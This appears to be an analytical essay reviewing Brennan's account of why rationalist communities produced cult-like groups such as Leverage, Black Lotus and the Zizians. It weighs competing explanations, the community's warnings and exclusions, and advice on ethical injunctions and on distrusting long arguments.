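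Brennan concludes that rationalist groups do better the more they deal with the outside world, and worse the more they discuss human psychology, especially their own members'. A programmer can test a program by running it, but there is no comparable test for a theory about a housemate's hidden motives. After five hours of discussion, even a small quarrel can seem profound and impossible to solve. The pattern also appears inside the groups. One Black Lotus member, stuck for years in a dead-end job, discovered he could run a team of a dozen when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. At Leverage, the people developing a cryptocurrency called Reserve did better than the people debugging one another.

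Laurenson's article supports this. Nevin Freeman, who worked on Reserve and still runs it, was skeptical when colleagues said they could sense information from one another at a distance. He asked them to tell him whether someone was standing on the other side of a wall. Nothing they showed him was convincing. Working on a business may have kept him practical, though practical people may also have been more likely to choose that work.

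Dama's collapse is harder to attribute to the kind of person who chooses inward-looking work, because he had not set out to make it his main job. He moved to California in 2017 to join a startup incubator at Leverage, but the incubator soon fell apart. He then went to work full-time on psychology, expecting it to be temporary. By mid-2018 he was having panic attacks and nightmares, and he still cannot drive. However, he had been curious about bodywork from the start and had suffered from nightmares before.

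It is less clear that the finding applies to the Zizians. Brennan "kind of" thinks it does, based on other interviews, but the interviewee who described friends shut in a house to talk does not think so. The group's theory of the brain's two halves invited endless self-examination, but LaSota and her friends had also brought a tugboat down from Alaska, a project with an unusually clear external test, which they failed. An outside goal might protect people only if they have some chance of reaching it.

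### The end of the world

Several interviewees thought consequentialism was one of the riskier ideas to take seriously. If only results matter, a large enough benefit can justify almost anything done to achieve it. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that they should therefore spend whatever time, money or emotional effort it took to cure him.

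The largest benefit of all would be averting the danger from AI. Brennan describes people who believe that humanity may soon die out but lack the skills to work on the problem. Some move from one small grant to the next. Others join any project that might help, or try to repair their own minds to become useful, which leads back to the long conversations. The stakes also distort people's sense of proportion. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that when every act has cosmic importance, a gunfight with the police can feel like the same kind of event as an argument about the dishes.

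Leverage fits this part of the explanation only loosely. According to Laurenson, most of its researchers ruled out AI research early on because they decided nobody could pursue it safely. But they did have a grand mission. Anders's chart of his life plan began with answering all philosophical questions and ended with improving the world as much as possible. That kind of grandiosity may matter more than any particular belief about AI.

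### How groups became isolated

Dill deliberately exploited people's habit of judging what is reasonable by asking those around them. Brennan writes that when a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill consulted several others, and if three thought he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed to talk to the objector.

Isolation at Leverage was more or less accidental. The staff lived together to save money and mostly dated one another, and the organization handled their meals and even their mail. The research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the saner ones could not correct the rest. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved them from group to group instead. Other rationalists made the isolation worse, because Leverage's staff had to defend their employer at parties and stopped going.

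### Who was responsible at Leverage?

Brennan's claim that Leverage had no single wrongdoer is only partly consistent with Laurenson's account, in which harm could spread from one colleague to another but someone at the top had a chance to slow it and did not. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, who was unusually good at bodywork, called a meeting about its dangers. Colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes, and she recommended slowing down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Leverage needed money, and bodywork impressed funders. Anders had also promised the investor Peter Thiel that within three years he would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at a discipline. The few people at Leverage who were already called masters, including Anders, were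 hard to criticize.

Knowing about cults did not help much either. Crotteau recalls that staff repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to avoid becoming one.

Laurenson is open about her friendships with several of the people she describes, including Dama. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris calls her article "paid propaganda" because she took $35,000 from a fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, who had also funded Leverage. The conflict of interest is real, but the article reports the screaming through the walls and the rebuke to Crotteau, which propaganda would probably omit.

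Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization that hosts LessWrong and once interned at Leverage, thought almost everything in Laurenson's article was literally true but that it emphasized the wrong things. He accused Leverage of placing spies in other organizations, trying to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism and telling many plain lies, none of which Laurenson covers. He also said several people at Leverage clearly had psychotic breaks, whereas she found little evidence of any. If he is right about the spying and lying, Brennan's account of well-meaning people hurting one another leaves out a good deal of deliberate misconduct.

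### Max Read's explanation

Read thinks that rationalism itself produces people whom cults can recruit. He starts with qualities that LessWrong looks for in its members, such as a willingness to admit error and to accept weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid. He writes that each quality is good, but that together they describe someone "convinced of their own inadequacy" and endlessly open to clever arguments. Most people can dismiss an idea because it sounds nuts, but a good rationalist feels obliged to refute it point by point and may fail.

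Brennan's 2022 post describes people who trust themselves too much, while Read describes people who trust themselves too little. Taylor's remark about outsourcing suggests how one person could do both at different times. The two accounts make different predictions, which nobody seems to have checked. If rationalism attracts susceptible people, they should be susceptible when they arrive, and if it makes them susceptible, they should become more so the longer they stay.

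Read also places rationalism in a Californian tradition that includes Scientology and est, a 1970s self-improvement program, rather than in the history of science. He spent a week reading forums and argues mostly from resemblance. Laurenson, however, documents an actual connection for Leverage. A funder introduced the staff to an energy healer in 2015, and several enrolled in her two-year course at about $10,000 each.

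### Are there really so many?

Brennan and Read both try to explain why rationalists produce so many of these groups, but nobody has shown that they produce more than other people do. Brennan also chose most of the cases because they had gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell what made them go wrong. Suppose there were 60 intense rationalist groups, six went bad, and five of those six spent hours discussing their members' psychology. If 45 of the 54 harmless groups did the same, the proportion would be five in six for both, so the discussions wouldn't explain why some groups went bad. Benton House and CFAR help a little as comparisons, but Brennan picked them too.

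To find out whether rationalists are unusually vulnerable to such groups, someone would have to define harm in advance and count all the intense rationalist groups, including the uneventful ones that nobody remembers. They would then have to do the same for similar people, such as other young Bay Area residents who live with their colleagues or join meditation groups. Brennan notes that the region has a long history of groups obsessed with their members' inner lives, so location may explain part of the pattern.

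Even killings are hard to compare. The United States has roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would have about one homicide in the roughly two years between the first and last of the four alleged killings, and a group of 150,000 readers of rationalist blogs would have nearly 20. Rationalists therefore look dangerous or peaceful depending on who counts as one, and neither figure is adjusted for the low murder rate among educated professionals.

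One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". On this view, abuse and murder happen everywhere, but people talk about them more when they come with an elaborate philosophy. Brennan leaves this possibility open, and it is a good reply to the essay's title, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* It is a weaker reply to the rest of the essay, because Dill's way of handling objectors worked as Brennan describes even if many other communities have someone like him.

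## How did the community respond, and what does Brennan recommend?

Some rationalists were worried about LaSota long before anybody died. From 2018 on, they kept her out of events, published warnings about her, and argued over how to treat people who liked her ideas.

### Keeping LaSota out of CFAR

LaSota attended three CFAR events between 2014 and 2018. What LaSota said there and in private alarmed CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon. *Key figure in 'Zizian' group tied to Vermont border patrol shooting* (Bauman and Brown, 2025) reports that LaSota told Salamon about good and evil halves of the brain and kept bringing up the apocalypse. LaSota and Danielson had agreed that only one half of Danielson's brain was good, so Danielson supposedly "had to be watched carefully".

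In 2018 Salamon tried to persuade a joint admissions committee of CFAR and MIRI to reject LaSota for a month-long summer fellowship, but the committee overruled her. When LaSota came, Salamon said she was "physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else". She later stopped inviting LaSota and asked that Bauckholt, who had come to an event in 2019, not be invited back either.

This makes Salamon look like a good judge of people, but she gave her account in 2025, after everyone knew the outcome, and she didn't say how many harmless people she also objected to. Someone who recalls pushing for LaSota's admission has since written on LessWrong that there was good reason to have her there, because she was smart and original. The same person has concluded that they cannot detect some kinds of pathology and should defer to others about whom to admit.

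The conflict continued after the exclusion. On the morning of the 2019 reunion, hours before the protest, LaSota emailed CFAR and MIRI members to say that the institutions no longer deserved their hopes.

### Two public warnings

After the protest, the website zizians.info published Mojave's profile of the group. Mojave had read LaSota's blog and the protesters' flyer, and had talked to at least one person who knew about the group's practices. He counted at least nine people around LaSota and told readers not to join them. He especially wanted to reach AI safety researchers, because he said LaSota approached them with offers of "mental tech". He warned that she urged recruits to leave trusted friends, family and partners, and told them things about their other half that supposedly only she could see, such as that it had a different gender. He advised anyone determined to try the sleep technique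 to do it alone or with a friend who had no interest in the result.

Danielson calls the site a smear that the press has copied uncritically, and says that Zajko secretly encouraged its author to fear LaSota. Even a LessWrong commenter who believes there was a criminal conspiracy thinks the profile gets some of LaSota's philosophy wrong. Mistakes like that matter in a warning because, as another commenter worried, people who expect a cartoon villain may take the blog too seriously when they find it more reasonable than that.

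The second warning came after the attack on Lind and the deaths of the Zajkos. According to Know Your Meme's *Zizian Murder Cult*, an anonymous author posted it on Medium on February 23, 2023, and the user DanielFilan reposted it on LessWrong. *A community alert about Ziz* said that LaSota had repeatedly called for the deaths of many classes of people, that she seemed to have faked her own death, and that police suspected people close to her of the Pennsylvania killings. The author knew of no concrete plans for more violence, but advised readers to take sensible precautions and pass on even minor information, privately if they preferred. The alert also asked readers to think about what to do if their best guess about the case was wrong.

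That last piece of advice was good. The author suggested that Danielson might have faked a suicide and reported that police had seen Danielson alive at Lind's property on the day of the 2022 attack. Danielson denies both and claims to have been on the other side of the country, citing records that include a Walmart order from the day before. Danielson also says the Vallejo police have confirmed that Danielson was not there.

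The alert had at least one practical use. A commenter wrote that rationalist meetup organizers already knew to keep LaSota out, and that the post was handy for those who did not. It was much less useful against the killings of January 2025, because neither Snyder nor Youngblut is among the seven people named in its summary. By then people had also stopped paying much attention to it. One reader, reviewing the best posts of 2023, saw little reason to read it in 2025 "unless Ziz gets back in the news". Somebody replied after the Vermont shootout that it was, unfortunately, relevant again.

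### The thread after the Vermont shootout

In early 2025 a LessWrong user who knew of the killings from news reports opened a *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*. The user asked what had happened, what might prevent more deaths and how to deal with journalists. The user also asked participants to look after their own safety first, then be brave and share what they knew. They could post under pseudonyms and have a language model rewrite their comments to disguise their style. Another member started a *Wiki on Suspects in Lind, Zajko, and Maland Killings* because the news was hard to follow.

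An acquaintance of Bauckholt's remembered her as a nonviolent nerd and wondered how to spot the early signs of the same change in a friend or in oneself. Nobody in the thread had a good answer. Someone sympathetic to LaSota's philosophy had argued on a podcast that rationalists should talk to people like LaSota instead of cutting them off. One commenter strongly disagreed and thought it wise to avoid such people if those around them start "dropping like flies". Another liked the idea of talking but asked how a community that meets in person could tell who wouldn't stab or shoot anyone.

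### Did the community make a mistake?

Salamon blamed part of the problem on how rationalists talk about AI. In *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, Al-Sibai reports that Salamon told *The New York Times* that people talk as if AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Salamon also thought that LaSota and her friends wanted to be main characters and decided to act as if they were when the community didn't give them the part.

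Yudkowsky told the paper that many early rationalists thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that many weird people then decided they had found their home. Most of them did no harm, so his point is hard to turn into a rule. One Bay Area rationalist recalled that LaSota's black robes hardly stood out at parties where other people wore cat ears, and that she was generally quiet.

Other members doubted that there was a lesson. One wrote on LessWrong that what happened was perhaps just bad luck, since CFAR had interviewed applicants, the two sides had long considered each other harmful, and nobody can screen a workshop for future murderers. After somebody posted Salamon's account of the 2018 fellowship, this member decided that the community could have done better. A different commenter proposed watching groups that look like cults, and someone replied, "Surveilling whose activities?"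 Surveillance before a crime has to target a particular person who has done nothing very bad.

### Brennan's advice to individuals

Brennan describes warning signs that people can look for in their own lives. A relationship that consists mostly of talk about psychology and social dynamics is a "yellow flag". It becomes a red flag if the talks last many hours and crowd out other activities, if they are mostly about the members' own feelings, or if they are tense and no fun. Brennan also suggests doing things with an external measure of success and testing beliefs against reality. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house.

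Many harmless groups will also show signs like these. Danielson says LaSota's circle, as Danielson knew it, talked philosophy, had its own jargon and built camper vans to live in, much like other rationalist friend groups. A commenter on the 2023 alert suggested a sensible approach to such false alarms. Wrongly suspecting one's own group does little harm, since it takes only a bit of thought, but wrongly accusing someone else's group can do real damage.

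Brennan also advises people to keep several social groups, ideally with some friends who aren't rationalists, and to keep work, housing and therapy separate. Someone who gets all three from one organization, as many people at Leverage did, can lose all three by leaving. When everyone around them seems to believe something, Brennan recommends that people check the argument themselves or ask an outsider they didn't meet through their friend group. That would have defeated Dill's trick of sending the one follower who agreed with him.

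Some of this advice is hard to follow for people with little money. Shared housing is often all they can afford, and Brennan's warning about joining a demanding group with nowhere else to go applies to those with the fewest alternatives, who may understand the risk but still need a place to live.

Finally, Brennan advises trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that one thing matters more than everything else. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, the whole argument is about 35% likely to be right. With twenty steps, it is about 12% likely. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument is a poor basis for an irreversible act.

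### Ethical injunctions

Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that one shouldn't do even with a really good argument for doing them. The idea has been in the community since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky set it out in "Ethical Injunctions", a post in the Sequences.

He still thought the results of an act matter, but he worried that human brains are unreliable judges of when a terrible act would have good results. People evolved to find noble reasons for doing what serves them, so a person can sincerely feel that breaking the rules is best for everybody and be wrong. Thinking harder may not help, because the person is still using the same brain.

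A flat rule against killing can work better than case-by-case judgment, as a made-up example shows. Suppose killing is the right choice in one of 10,000 situations, and the person in that situation recognizes this. Suppose also that 1% of the people in the other 9,999 situations, or about 100 people, wrongly convince themselves that it is. Then about 100 of the 101 people who are convinced are wrong, so someone who cares only about results should want all 101 to refuse, including the one with the correct argument.

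Yudkowsky was reasoning about policies, as LaSota did in the doctrine of never yielding, but he wanted a policy that would protect people from their own mistakes rather than one that would deter attackers.

I doubt that reminding people of the rule is enough. The post had been online for fourteen years when Lind's tenants attacked him. A ban on murder also usually allows self-defense, so someone who sees an eviction as an attack could believe they were following the rule. In blog posts, LaSota told readers to reject morality and never to do something because it was right. A reader who accepted that would probably see an ethical injunction as one more thing to overcome.

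### Warning people and staying in touch

Brennan also recommends that rationalists give newcomers realistic expectations and consider whether they could offer more of them the support they need to become useful members. Brennan says they should be honest about whether someone will ever get a job in AI safety, and should not treat people who can't get one as uncool or see their lives as pointless. When someone's group is going wrong, Brennan advises keeping up a relationship with that person and having normal conversations, without attacking them or making them defend the group.

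The last suggestion conflicts with the warnings. If everyone knows that a group is bad, its members have to explain themselves at every party, and Leverage's staff ended up going to fewer parties. The stigma may have been deserved, but it left them with fewer people who could have told them their ideas about demons were strange.

Excluding someone and staying in touch with them are partly compatible, because a meetup organizer can ban a person who makes threats while an old friend keeps calling. This works best early on, and Brennan is talking about groups that are "heading towards" trouble, not ones whose members face murder charges. It also requires the person to respond, and Bauckholt had cut off her friends a year and a half before she died. Contact can also draw the friend toward the group. A LessWrong commenter noted that Bauckholt seems to have started out by telling LaSota's side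 of the story without accepting her ideology.

Danielson's recovery is some evidence for staying in touch. Danielson moved to a small town in 2022 and at first hid an extreme distrust of people who ate meat. But the neighbors were repeatedly kind in ways that Danielson's cynical theory of human nature could not explain, so Danielson had to revise it. Danielson says this happened without anyone having to win an argument about veganism. The neighbors were not rationalists, which fits Brennan's advice about having other friends.

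When Danielson asked to return to LessWrong in 2026, a moderator left the post up but refused to approve any more unless they gave concrete details about the case. The moderator was sorry if Danielson had been caught up in this through no fault of their own, but said the implicit threat of violence would distort any discussion. The moderator said the policy would last at least until the Ziz and Zajko trials ended, and probably indefinitely. Danielson replied that they had played no part in the violence and that moderators could act if a post crossed a line. Another member argued that communities should want to learn "de-ostracization", and that the bar for return should be high but possible to meet.

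The moderator's fear is understandable, since Snyder is accused of killing a man he had no known connection to. But a ban based on how other people might behave gives Danielson little chance to earn a way back. Some members suggested a reasonable compromise in which Danielson would blog elsewhere and interested LessWrong readers could find the posts.

### Someone who only reads a blog

Much of Brennan's advice assumes there is a group to leave or avoid, so it would not have helped Snyder much if he mainly read LaSota's posts. He had no shared house to move out of, as far as anyone has reported, and no ten-hour meetings to stop attending.

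The advice about checking beliefs with outsiders and distrusting long arguments could still reach a reader like that. One former devotee of LaSota's blog has described on LessWrong how she got hooked. Her first reaction was horror, but someone she trusted had recommended the blog, and she thought a good rationalist ought to keep taking it seriously. That person soon withdrew the recommendation, but by then she was hooked and had nobody to steer her out. An outside friend might have told her to take her horror seriously.

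It also matters who gives the advice. Snyder called himself Yudkowsky's student, so he might have given more weight to a clear statement against killing from Yudkowsky than from a stranger. This is a guess, and in his letter from jail Snyder tried to correct Yudkowsky rather than ask for guidance.

### The essay's reception

Leslie (2025), a writer outside the community, called Brennan's essay "fascinating" in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* and accepted most of it, including the claim that decision theory led to the violence. Leslie compared the case with the Waco siege, where negotiations failed partly because the FBI couldn't quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world. The comparison makes Brennan's claim more plausible but is not new evidence about the Zizians.

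Leslie is more interested in Silicon Valley than in how to prevent such groups, and he does not discuss Brennan's advice. He thinks innovators and cranks have a lot in common, since both must believe in things that don't exist yet and ignore people who call them ridiculous. His example is Jack Parsons, who helped invent space rockets and also took part in magical rituals with L. Ron Hubbard, who later founded Scientology. Parsons had an external test of success, which was whether his rockets flew. This made him a better engineer, but it did not stop him from believing in the occult.
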